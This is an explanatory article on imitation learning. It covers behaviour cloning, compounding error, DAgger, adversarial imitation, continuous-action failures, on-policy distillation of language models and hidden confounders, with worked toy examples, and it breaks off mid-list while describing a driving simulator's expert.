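# Imitation learning from expert trajectories and state-only demonstrations

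## What is imitation learning, and what does it assume about the expert?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of another agent's behaviour. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, trains a system by trial and error, and requires someone to write a reward function that scores the system's behaviour. Many people can drive considerately, for example, but hardly any could write a reward function for it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), lists "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for the field.

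The expert is the source of the demonstrations, and the learner is the system being trained. The word "expert" does not imply skill here. According to *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), the expert may be a person, a rule of thumb or an exact optimisation algorithm. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) adds existing control programs, historical data and mixtures of several experts. The expert is now often another neural network.

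### The vocabulary

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment (a car is left of centre on a straight road), and an *action* is what the agent does there (steer right). The *transition* function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. An agent that follows a policy for a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* H, produces a sequence of states and actions called a *trajectory*.

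Each step also earns a reward, and the *return* J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns over a run. In imitation learning, the learner never observes the reward, and only the analyst uses it, to measure performance. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the learner's task as coming close to the expert's return under this hidden reward function.

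The last term is the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action. A policy affects the return only through its occupancy measure. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) write the return as a sum, over steps and state-action pairs, of the probability of visiting each pair times its reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return, whatever the reward is.

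### Behaviour cloning on a small table

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: the state is the input, and the expert's action is the label to predict. Given N recorded pairs of state and action, the learner picks the policy that minimises

(1/N) × Σ −log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

that is, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the expert actually did. The formula falls out of maximum likelihood. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms do not depend on the policy, so they drop out. This is why behaviour cloning needs neither a model of the environment nor any practice in it.

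Suppose one drive of 100 steps gives these counts (the numbers are invented):

| State | Steer left | Hold straight | Steer right | Learned probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Centred | 4 | 72 | 4 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 |
| Right of centre | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 |
| On the verge | 0 | 0 | 0 | no data |

The solution is the observed frequency of each action in each state. In each row, the learner maximises the sum of count × log probability, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, the ratio of count to probability is the same for every action, so the probabilities are proportional to the counts. In the top row, using natural logarithms, the observed frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8 give a penalty of 0.50 per observation, while an even split between the two actions gives 0.69. Putting 0.99 on steering right gives 0.93, because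 the two occasions on which the driver held straight then carry very large penalties.

The learner reproduces both the expert's usual choices and how much they vary, even though each record contains only the action chosen and not the expert's probabilities for each action. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the absence of these probabilities to distinguish imitation from knowledge distillation, where a second network learns from the first network's full probabilities.

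The table also gives an estimate of the occupancy measure. The driver was centred for 80 of the 100 steps and held straight for 72 of those. Dividing 0.72 by 0.80 gives the 0.9 in the policy column. If each centred step earns one point and every other step earns nothing, the drive's return is 80 out of a possible 100.

No demonstration visited the verge, so every choice of probabilities in the bottom row gives the same loss. Xu and colleagues fill such rows with equal probabilities. In practice there are far too many states for a table, so engineers fit a neural network instead, which generalises to unvisited states from similar ones in the demonstrations. The objective doesn't measure how well the network behaves in those unvisited states.

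### Where the method is in use

Behaviour cloning began with driving. In the late 1980s ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van, learned from recordings of human driving to map camera images directly to steering commands. Self-driving research still uses behaviour cloning. In robot manipulation, a person can guide the arm by hand while the robot records its joint angles as states and its joint torques as actions. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Learning from Observation*, add that such recordings can be hard or even impossible to collect. Gammelli and colleagues recommend demonstrations where exploration would be costly or dangerous, and suggest reinforcement learning where a good simulator makes practice easy. The expert can also be a slow program, as in Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's description of a network that learned to order factory jobs from a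 heuristic scheduler and went on to handle much larger scheduling problems.

The largest application of imitation learning is now training language models. After a model has trained on a broad collection of text, developers usually put it through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example responses. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, formulate this stage as behaviour cloning, with the same objective as above. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The transition just appends the chosen token to the text, so the environment is simpler than a road or a kitchen. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists instruction following, adaptation to particular domains and safety tuning among the uses of supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also prepares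 models for reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that its search agent needed fine-tuning first, because otherwise it produced nothing well-formed enough to grade.

The expert in these cases may be a human writer or a stronger model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes fine-tuning data that came mainly from two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. For one phase of that training, the developers kept every trajectory, correct or not, so the models were also trained to copy any mistakes in those trajectories.

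### What the method takes for granted

Behaviour cloning works well when several assumptions about the expert, the learner and the recorded demonstrations hold. Papers state some of these assumptions formally and leave others unstated.

- The behaviour is worth copying. A learner that trains on a driver who rolls through stop signs will roll through stop signs. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most of the literature implicitly assumes optimal or nearly optimal experts, and that this "rarely holds in practice".

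- The demonstrations come from one consistent policy. If half the drivers in the data pass a fallen tree on the left and half on the right, a learner that minimises squared error in the steering angle takes the average and hits the tree. The logarithmic loss on a table like the one above would keep both options at one half each, which is better, though the learner might then change its mind halfway round.

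- The learner observes what the expert acted on. A driver pulls over on hearing a siren, and a learner with a camera and no microphone finds only that drivers sometimes pull over for no visible reason.

- Expert and learner have the same controls and dynamics. Burnwal and colleagues spell this out as identical action spaces and identical transition probabilities, and their example of failure is a robot with a low speed limit that tries to copy a fast one.

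- The data cover the states the learner will meet. ALVINN's human drivers kept close to the middle of the road, so the recordings held no lesson in getting back from the edge. Once a small mistake has carried the learner somewhere unfamiliar, further mistakes become likelier, a process known as compounding error.

- The policy class can represent the expert. The policy class is the set of policies that the learner can choose from, and the assumption that the expert's policy is in it goes by the name of realizability. A rule that steers in strict proportion to the distance from the centre line cannot copy a driver who ignores small drifts and corrects large ones sharply, however many hours of driving it sees.

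- Somebody recorded the actions. A video of a cook flipping an omelette shows where the pan went but not the forces at the wrist, so there is no label to predict.

Coverage can fail even in a very small problem. Xu and colleagues give an example with two good states, a dead end and a horizon of two. The expert's action earns one point and leads to a good state, while the other action earns nothing and leads to the dead end for the rest of the run. Runs begin in either good state with equal probability, but both available demonstrations happen to begin in the same one. The learner, which keeps a separate table for each step, has to guess at the first step whenever it starts in the other state. It guesses wrong half the time, so a quarter of all runs earn nothing. Although the learner copies every recorded action exactly, its expected return is 1.5, compared with the expert's 2.

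Measuring error on held-out examples, the usual check in machine learning, catches only some of these failures. If the policy class is too narrow, the error stays high. The unheard siren also raises the error, but an expert who acts at random would raise it in the same way. Bad expert behaviour does not raise it, since a learner can predict a consistently bad driver as accurately as a good one. Nor does poor coverage, because the held-out examples come from the expert's own trajectories and contain the same gaps. *Large Language Model Post-Training* warns that a language model's behaviour can look robust when the model continues curated text written by others, yet be brittle when it continues its own.

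### Matching the expert and doing well

Most theory about imitation measures success by the *imitation gap*, J(expert) − J(learner). *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) calls a small gap the learner's fundamental goal. Foster and colleagues prove that the gap is probably small given enough demonstrations and a policy class that contains the expert. The expert in their theorems can be any policy, and they stress that they do not assume it is optimal.

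Behavioral cloning never uses the reward, so the bound on its imitation gap holds for any reward function whose total stays within a fixed range, even one that rewards bad behavior. For example, if the reward is one point per speeding offence, a small imitation gap means that the learner speeds almost as often as the driver it copied, or more often. The guarantee is therefore general, but its value is limited because it applies equally whether the expert drives carefully or recklessly.

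The distance from the learner to the best possible policy splits into two parts:

J(best) − J(learner) = [J(best) − J(expert)] + [J(expert) − J(learner)]

Imitation guarantees bound only the second bracket. If a guarantee puts the learner within 5 points of the earlier driver, who scored 80 out of 100, the learner may still fall 25 points short of a perfect drive. More recordings of the same driver can shrink the 5-point gap, but the guarantee does not bound the 20-point gap between that driver and a perfect score.

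A researcher who wants to say how close a learned policy is to optimal also needs to know or assume how good the expert is. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) assumes that the expert's return is within some small ε of the best achievable, in addition to the conditions that cloning needs. The total shortfall is then at most ε plus the imitation gap. The size of ε can't be determined from the demonstrations alone, so researchers have to test the expert or take its quality on trust.

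Practitioners often say that a model can at best become as good as the demonstrator it imitates, a claim made in *What Broke & Why*. This is a fair rule of thumb but not a theorem, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis agree that imitation learning is not in general meant to beat its expert. The guarantees set a lower bound on the learner's return but no upper bound, so a learner can outperform its expert by luck or by happening to drop some of the expert's mistakes. Cloning does not encourage this, because it counts any departure from the expert's action as an error, even an improvement. Zeng and colleagues note that language models trained only with supervised fine-tuning generally do less well than those that go on to reinforcement learning. They explain this partly by the ability of a learned reward to guide a model towards good responses that the demonstrations never contained.

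## How closely can a learner copy an expert whose actions are recorded?

Suppose a model trained to copy an expert driver picks the wrong action on 1% of steps when tested on states from the expert's recordings. If a run lasts H = 100 steps and the errors are independent, the model finishes without a deviation in only 0.99^100 of runs, or about 37%. It leaves the expert's path at some point in the other 63%, even though a 1% error rate would be good in most of machine learning.

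### Compounding error

The cost of a deviation depends on what happens afterwards. Assume the worst: each step earns at most one point, and a learner that has left the expert's path once earns nothing more. Write ε for the error rate per step. The chance that the learner has deviated by step h is at most h × ε, and adding this up over the run gives an expected loss of at most ε × H(H + 1)/2. For the cloned driver that is 50.5 points out of 100. (With independent errors the loss comes to about 37.)

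The classical bound, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010, is ε × H². With the driver's numbers it comes to 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 points, which is vacuous because no learner could lose more than that. It is larger than 50.5 because it also has to hold when ε is only an average over the run. A learner that always errs at the first step and never afterwards also has an average error of 1%, and it can lose all 100 points. Foster and colleagues restate the argument and add that this kind of analysis can't avoid the quadratic growth, even for an environment with three states.

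When a learner copies an expert's actions, doubling the length of the task can quadruple the performance lost to errors, even if the error rate stays the same. In ordinary supervised learning, doubling the number of predictions only doubles the number of errors.

### Asking the expert along the way

The worst case leaves no way back. A real driver who drifts left simply steers right, but recordings of competent drivers, like ALVINN's, seldom contain such corrections. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, gets the missing lessons from the expert directly:

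1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Run that policy in the environment and record the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new policy on all of it.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new policy.

In interactive imitation, the learner trains on the states it visits, so ε can stand for its error rate on its own trajectories rather than on the expert's.

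That change helps when mistakes are easy to undo. The imitation gap is the sum, over the learner's own steps, of the return lost by taking the learner's action instead of the expert's and then letting the expert take over. Let μ be the largest such loss for any state and action, which Foster and colleagues call the recoverability parameter. A learner that errs on a fraction ε of its steps then has a gap of at most μ × ε × H.

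On a wide, quiet road, one wrong turn of the wheel might lose the driver μ = 2 points before the expert straightens the car. The bound for the 1% driver then falls from 100 points to 2. On a mountain road without a barrier, a single wrong turn can ruin the whole run, so μ is close to 100 and the bound is as useless as before. DAgger also needs an expert who is willing to label thousands of states that the learner reached, which Foster and colleagues note can be expensive or impossible.

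### Practising without the expert

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Ho and Ermon in 2016, trains a learner from a fixed set of demonstrations. The learner can run in the environment without limit, but it receives no reward from the environment and cannot query the expert. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner is trained by reinforcement learning, with a high reward for pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. Training alternates between the two networks. If no discriminator can do better than chance, the learner has the same occupancy measure as the expert, and therefore the same return under any reward.

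Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write the aim of such methods as a game:

minimise over policies π the maximum over rewards r of [J_r(expert) − J_r(π)]

where J_r is the return under reward r. A learner that spends a tenth of its time on the verge does badly in this game, because a reward of minus one for every step on the verge exposes it. The cloning loss contains no such penalty.

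A learner that can practise may need fewer demonstrations. Li and colleagues compare results for problems small enough to write as a table, with a deterministic expert and total reward scaled to at most one. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of steps, H, for cloning, but only with the square root of H for an adversarial method. At 100 steps, the adversarial method therefore needs a tenth as many demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms, but it also needs a number of practice runs that grows with the square of the number of states. If the expert acts at random, Li and colleagues prove that halving the gap between learner and expert can still take four times as many demonstrations, however much the learner practises. The same adversarial approach also works on states alone when the actions weren't recorded, though it has its own difficulties there.

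### Plain cloning does better than its reputation

For over a decade the usual reading of these results was that cloning suffers quadratically from the horizon and that interaction is the cure. In 2024 Foster and colleagues showed that much of the problem came from the analysis. They assume that the expert is deterministic, that the policy class contains it, and that the learner minimises the logarithmic loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

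J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, M the number of policies in the class and R the largest total reward that a run can earn. H does not appear. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the bound comes to 0.14 × R. For a task that earns one point for success and nothing for failure, the gap is at most 0.14 whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a point, then R = H and the bound is 14 points out of 100. Dependence on the horizon is then linear, where the classical bound had a square.

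The proof uses the probability that the learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run, rather than at a single step. They produce the same trajectory until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions. The proof therefore does not need to switch from the expert's states to the learner's, the step that previously introduced the extra factor of H. The learner loses no reward in a run without disagreement, and at most R in a run with one.

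The 1% driver shows why longer runs need not make imitation worse. It disagrees with the expert somewhere in 63% of runs, so a candidate policy this bad would match all five of five independent demonstrations with probability 0.37^5, or less than 1%. Under the logarithmic loss, a single mismatch rules out a deterministic candidate. A fixed error rate per step becomes easier to detect as the horizon H grows, so a learner that fits whole trajectories is less and less likely to keep the constant ε that the classical argument assumes.

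| Method | Bound on the imitation gap, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Cloning, classical analysis | R × H × log M / n |
| DAgger | μ × H × log M / n |
| Cloning with logarithmic loss, deterministic expert | R × log M / n |
| Cloning with logarithmic loss, random expert | √(σ² × log M / n) + R × log n × log M / n |

The linear dependence on the horizon requires that log M not grow with H. This can hold if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a driving network or a language model does. If it keeps a separate policy for each step, log M grows in proportion to H and the dependence becomes quadratic again, though DAgger can still help. With shared parameters and one point per step, DAgger's bound is better only when μ is well below one. Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm, interactive or not, can improve on the linear dependence for every policy class. Their counterexample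 has two states, two actions and μ = 1, so the limit applies even in a small environment where mistakes are easy to recover from.

The last row of the table covers an expert who acts at random. Here σ² measures how much the return varies because of the expert's random choices, and it is never more than R². Learning is slower than from a deterministic expert, since the number of demonstrations must roughly quadruple to halve the gap. One mismatch rules out a wrong candidate when the expert is deterministic, but telling a driver who turns left half the time from one who does so 51% of the time takes on the order of ten thousand observations. With one point per step, the worst case again needs a number of demonstrations that grows with H², even if the learner can ask the expert what to do. The growth becomes linear in H if no single action can change the expected return by much in either direction.

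Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks whose length they could vary. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk to the right by controlling its joints. The state has 17 numbers and the action has 6. The expert was a small network trained by reinforcement learning for 500,000 steps and made deterministic by always playing its average action. The learner had the same architecture with new weights, so it could represent the expert's policy and realizability held. With rewards rescaled to keep the expert's average return at one, the gap between expert and learner did not depend on the horizon. In the Atari game BeamRider, the gap shrank slightly as runs got longer.

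In a task where the learner had to close every open bracket in the right order, by contrast, the gap between learner and expert grew with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer strings. This is consistent with the theorem, since log M then grows too. The phrase "independent of the horizon" can therefore mislead, because in many real tasks longer runs are also harder.

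### Why continuous actions are harder

A robot arm applies a torque rather than choosing from a list of actions, and a learned torque will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that these small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that look harmless.

The systems are exponentially stable, so the effect of a push dies out exponentially fast, both under the expert's control and with no control. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so a small change in the state produces a small change in its action. The learner doesn't know the dynamics and cannot practise. If its policy is also smooth and deterministic, or smooth with random noise that doesn't depend on the state, then for some of these systems its error when it controls the system is exponentially larger in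 H than the best achievable error on the expert's own states. The result applies to any algorithm that produces such a policy without practice, including cloning, offline reinforcement learning and some versions of inverse reinforcement learning.

Feedback from the learner's own reactions can amplify errors even in a stable system, as a toy example with invented numbers shows. Let x be a sideways deviation and u the control. In system A the next deviation is 0.9x + u, and A's expert applies u = −0.2x. In system B the control has the opposite effect, so the next deviation is 0.9x − u, and B's expert applies u = 0.2x. Each expert shrinks the deviation to 0.7x at every step. But A's expert in system B produces 0.9x + 0.2x = 1.1x, which multiplies a deviation by nearly 14,000 over 100 steps. If the demonstrations all start at x = 0, they stay there, and the recordings from A and B are identical.

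In the toy version, the learner can avoid the problem by leaving x alone, because both systems settle down by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out with a construction that starts from two-dimensional systems. The learner again faces two candidate pairs of system and expert, each expert stabilises only its own system, and the data are not enough to determine which pair is the real one. But here doing nothing would copy the expert badly on the demonstrated states. No policy of the simple kind can copy the expert well on those states and also keep both systems stable, so small errors blow up in at least one of them.

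In a simulation of the hard system, an ordinary network trained with a squared-error loss drifted badly. Using random controls or no control at all led to larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and by the end both approaches did better than every learned policy.

#### What robot engineers do about it

Many robot policies use *action chunking*, in which the network predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out without looking at the new state in between. This weakens the harmful feedback. Suppose a learner that has wrongly settled on A's expert runs in system B and plans eight actions at a time. It predicts that the deviation will shrink to 0.7 times its size at each step, so it plans ever smaller corrections. These push the wrong way, but they shrink as planned instead of growing with the deviation, so the system's natural damping outweighs them. Each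 chunk of eight reduces the deviation to about 80% of its starting size. With chunks of four, the deviation still grows, but only about sixfold over 100 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues found the same ordering in their simulation. They used a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. It did better than the ordinary network even when predicting one action at a time, and predicting chunks of four and eight actions improved it further. Engineers usually justify diffusion policies by their ability to represent several different ways of doing a task, such as passing a tree on either side. That cannot explain the improvement here, because the simulated expert had only one way of doing the task. A diffusion policy's randomness can vary with the state, so the lower bound does not apply to it. The evidence that this explains the improvement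 comes from experiments on a system built to be hard, and Simchowitz and colleagues call it informal.

Chunking relies on the system being stable on its own. If the dynamics are unstable, as with a pole balanced on end, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that expert trajectories alone are not enough in general, whatever the algorithm or policy class. Even then, plain cloning keeps the errors under control if the expert stabilizes the system and the expert's trajectories spread out enough around the usual path. In the toy example, a few recordings with x away from zero would show which way the expert corrects.

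*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses a simpler way than DAgger to record an expert's corrections. Engineers add random noise of a fixed size to the expert's actions during recording. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the expert's corrections go into the data. According to this analysis, near-optimal imitation doesn't require the repeated expert queries that DAgger uses.

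#### Why the two results are compatible

Foster and colleagues prove that compounding error can vanish from the bound, while Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it can be exponential. The results are compatible because they measure closeness differently. The 2024 theorem by Foster and colleagues requires the learner's distribution over trajectories to overlap with the expert's, as measured by Hellinger distance. This is reasonable with a short list of actions, because a learner can choose "left" exactly when the expert does, which makes their trajectories identical. With continuous actions, two deterministic drivers whose steering angles always differ by a thousandth of a degree never produce the same trajectory. Their Hellinger distance is then as large as it can be, and the bound guarantees only that the gap is no more than a multiple of R. Simchowitz and colleagues show that no learner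 can make this distance small from data for deterministic policies in continuous spaces.

The Walker2d experiment has continuous actions, but it doesn't contradict the lower bound, which guarantees only that some stable systems are hard. Walker2d evidently isn't one of them for this expert. A new robot could be, so it would need to be tested.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Foster and colleagues' guarantee also depends on realizability. Without it, the error bound can again grow with the horizon. If even the best available policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, the general bound for cloning that counts errors contains the term R × H × ε, which is the full 100 points for the 1% driver. This situation is common, such as when a small language model learns from one many times its size, or a robot learns from a person who sees things that its camera misses.

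For language models, the interactive method is *on-policy distillation*. The student model generates its own responses, and the teacher model computes the probability of each token in them. This often works better than supervised fine-tuning, and several papers from 2026 try to explain why.

*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) first tested a student that could in principle represent its teacher exactly. The teacher was a base model improved by reinforcement learning, and the student was a fresh copy of the same base model. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, fine-tuning on the teacher's responses matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation improved neither accuracy nor speed. Another student was fine-tuned on responses from a much stronger model of a different family, which solves over 95% of the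 GSM8K school mathematics problems. That student fell well short of its teacher. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that compounding error is the main reason for using interaction to train language models.

Their theorem treats a whole response as one action, so no horizon is involved. Suppose that once in C responses the teacher solves a problem by a route the student can represent, and otherwise it uses a route the student cannot. Both routes earn full marks. A student that learns only from recorded responses then needs a number of demonstrations proportional to C. If C is 1,000, almost all of the data is useless to it. An interactive student can instead try its own route and ask the teacher to evaluate it.

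The teacher's opinion has to be useful, though. Zhang and colleagues prove that interaction works if the teacher's preferences either track the true reward or depart from it only in ways that the student can't express. In their example, an action is a point in the plane and earns a reward if it lies above the horizontal axis. The expert's actions cluster around (−2, 2). A student whose cluster must be centred on the vertical axis copies the expert's height and succeeds 97.7% of the time. A student whose centre must have equal coordinates has to compromise between the expert's height and sideways position, so it centres on (0, 0) and succeeds half the time. The choice of teacher also matters in practice. Distillation from one 7-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score on competition mathematics from 25.0% to 32.8%, while distillation from another teacher of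 the same size raised it only to 27.1%.

A learner can score nearly as well as an expert without copying it closely. Zhang and colleagues compared the large model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. The total variation distance between their distributions of response length alone was 30 percentage points, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. A guarantee that bounds the accuracy gap by the distance between the two models would be far too pessimistic here.

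Even when realizability holds, noise in the expert's actions can greatly increase the number of demonstrations needed. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes realizability and studies an expert that takes its intended action with probability 1 − η at each step, and otherwise an action from some noise distribution. The learner has to match the return of the noise-free expert, which it never observes. From recordings alone, the number of demonstrations must grow like 1/(1 − η)^(H+2), which is about 46,000 with 10% noise and 100 steps. This is because fewer than one recording in 37,000 gets through 100 steps without noise, as calculated at the start of this section, so the later part of the noise-free expert's path hardly ever appears in the data.

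If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about the states the learner reaches, and knows the noise level and distribution, the requirement grows only with H². In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics, their version of on-policy distillation clearly beat both cloning and standard distillation when the teacher was noisy, and roughly matched them when the teacher was clean. This is consistent with the work of Zhang and colleagues, who asked whether the student matched the teacher's actual behaviour, including its mistakes.

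#### Copying values instead of actions

If the expert's policy is too complicated to copy, the learner might try to match the expert's return without matching its actions. For example, a driver might choose between two equally fast lanes by the colour of the car ahead. The learner would need this colour rule to copy the driver's policy, but not to copy the driver's *value function*, which is the expected return from taking a given action and then letting the driver finish the run. For that, it only needs to learn that the lanes are equally good.

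*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm, OVI, for learners whose class of value functions contains the expert's. OVI learns the policy one time step at a time. At each step, it runs the policy learned so far to see which states come next and asks the expert for its action in each. It then alternates between finding the value function that scores the expert's actions highest relative to the learner's and shifting the learner's probabilities towards the actions with higher values under that function. The number of queries depends on the size of the value-function class, not on the complexity of the expert's policy. The bound is large, with a factor of H^5, so it is better evidence that the approach can work than a guide to how many queries it needs.

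Viano and colleagues compared cloning, DAgger and OVI on four standard control tasks, using an expert network 64 neurons wide and learners between 2 and 64 neurons wide. Cloning and DAgger did well at 64 neurons but got worse as the learners shrank, while OVI kept a high return even at 2 neurons. In a separate synthetic task, OVI's return approached the expert's faster than DAgger's did, although its trajectories never became more like the expert's.

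This requires interaction. Viano and colleagues construct two environments, each with three states and two steps, for learners that have only recordings. Any learner that derives its policy purely from values falls at least a quarter of a point short of the expert in one of them, however many demonstrations it has. Such a learner must treat actions of equal value alike, so it takes actions that the expert never took and reaches states where the recordings don't help.

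The learner also needs the right kind of prior knowledge. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that can look up the expert's true value for any state and action, which is more information than OVI gets. But this learner has only a class of policies to choose from, and if the expert's policy is outside that class, the values do not improve its statistical guarantee. OVI avoids this limitation because it starts with a class of value functions that includes the expert's.

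When the expert is optimal, the class doesn't need to contain the true value function. It can instead contain a crude substitute that gives the maximum score to every action the expert ever takes and zero to all others. This works because an optimal expert takes only the best actions. With a suboptimal expert, relying on the substitute is unsafe, and even unlimited queries may not help.

For example, suppose a task has one step and the learner's class contains only the crude substitute. The expert picks an action worth one point 90% of the time and an action worth zero 10% of the time, so it earns 0.9 on average. The substitute assigns both actions a value of one, so a policy derived from it picks them equally often and earns 0.5 on average. Further queries only confirm that the expert uses both actions. OVI's main guarantee still covers suboptimal experts if the class contains the expert's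 true value function, which assigns the second action a value of zero.

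## What if the expert sees or knows more than the learner?

Suppose an expert drives past a parked van in 1,000 scenes that look identical to the learner, whose camera shows only the van. In 100 of them a pedestrian stands behind the van. The expert sits high enough to see the pedestrian and brakes in exactly those scenes. Behaviour cloning learns to brake with the observed frequency, 10%, so a perfect clone brakes in about 100 scenes, chosen at random. About 10 of those contain a pedestrian, so the clone brakes unnecessarily about 90 times and fails to brake for about 90 pedestrians.

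A policy designed for the learner's own view would slow down every time. If slowing loses one point and failing to slow for a pedestrian loses 100, then over the 1,000 scenes the expert loses 100 points, the cautious policy loses 1,000 and the clone loses 9,100. The cautious policy loses 900 points more than the expert because of its worse view, and no learner with that camera can close this gap. The clone loses 8,100 points more than the cautious policy because it copies the expert. More demonstrations only make the clone's estimate of the 10% more precise, and the cautious policy scores worst of the three on the cloning loss because it contradicts the expert in 900 scenes. DAgger's expert labels don't help either, since the expert would again brake in one such scene out of ten.

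The pedestrian is a *confounder*, a hidden variable that influences both the expert's action and the outcome. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a driver reacts to car horns but the dataset holds only images. In one version, the learner can match the driver perfectly because what it sees makes up for the missing sound. In another, every policy open to the learner scores 0.5 on average, while the driver scores 1. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test that distinguishes such cases using a diagram of what causes what, though someone has to supply the diagram. Recordings are even less useful if the hidden factor is more common where the learner works than where the expert did. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*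 (2021) proves that if the reward depends on such a factor, the recordings no longer determine the right policy.

### When extra information misleads

A learner can also fail because it sees too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave the first clear account of this problem, using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained with the dashboard in view can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking. If the dashboard is masked out, the network has to rely on the view of the road instead.

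The learner's own previous action can mislead it in the same way. Suppose a driver brakes only from step 41 to step 60 of a 100-step recording. The rule "repeat the last action" correctly predicts 97 of the 99 actions after the first, but a learner that starts by cruising and follows this rule never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, hopping with a simulated one-legged robot, and playing three Atari games. One learner received the previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a number drawn on the screen. The other received random noise in its place or, in the games, the original picture. Both used the same network and demonstrations, and both reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. With more demonstrations, the learner without the previous action approached the expert's reward. The learner with it needed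 many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the learner with the previous action earned less reward even though its held-out error was lower.

They also cite driving results from Wang and colleagues in a near-photorealistic video game. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved prediction of the expert, but it cut the distance driven by almost half and raised collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. Codevilla and colleagues confirmed the problem in realistic driving later in 2019.

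As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network on random subsets of its inputs and then searching for the subset that works. They search either by running the candidate policies and comparing their total reward, or by asking the expert about states where the candidates disagree. On the hopping task, tens of runs were enough, while GAIL needed about 1,500. But the first option needs a reward signal, which imitation learning normally lacks, and the second did not work on the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that separate cleanly into causes and distractions, and raw pixels do not.

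Later work has mostly looked for easier ways to tell which inputs matter. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the previous action specifically and doesn't require the learner to practise. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) finds misleading inputs by varying the starting state of a run, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human was looking. A learner can be confused even without feedback from past actions. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a coffee-making robot whose training scenes always show the cup next to a bowl may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

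### Changing the expert instead of the learner

Driving simulators make the van problem worse. Engineers usually generate demonstrations with an expert program that reads the simulator's internal state, so it knows the position and speed of every road user, including those no camera could see. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts the learner's performance. They reduced three mismatches, which they call asymmetries, between the learner and PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for the CARLA simulator.

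- Visibility: the old expert reacted to hidden pedestrians. The new one ignores road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, with allowances for weather and time of day. The learner doesn't receive the speed limit, so the expert also drives no faster than the typical traffic around it.

- Uncertainty: the old expert knew exact speeds and accelerations, so it could pass other cars with tiny margins. The new one brakes for visible hazards nearby, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic at unprotected turns.

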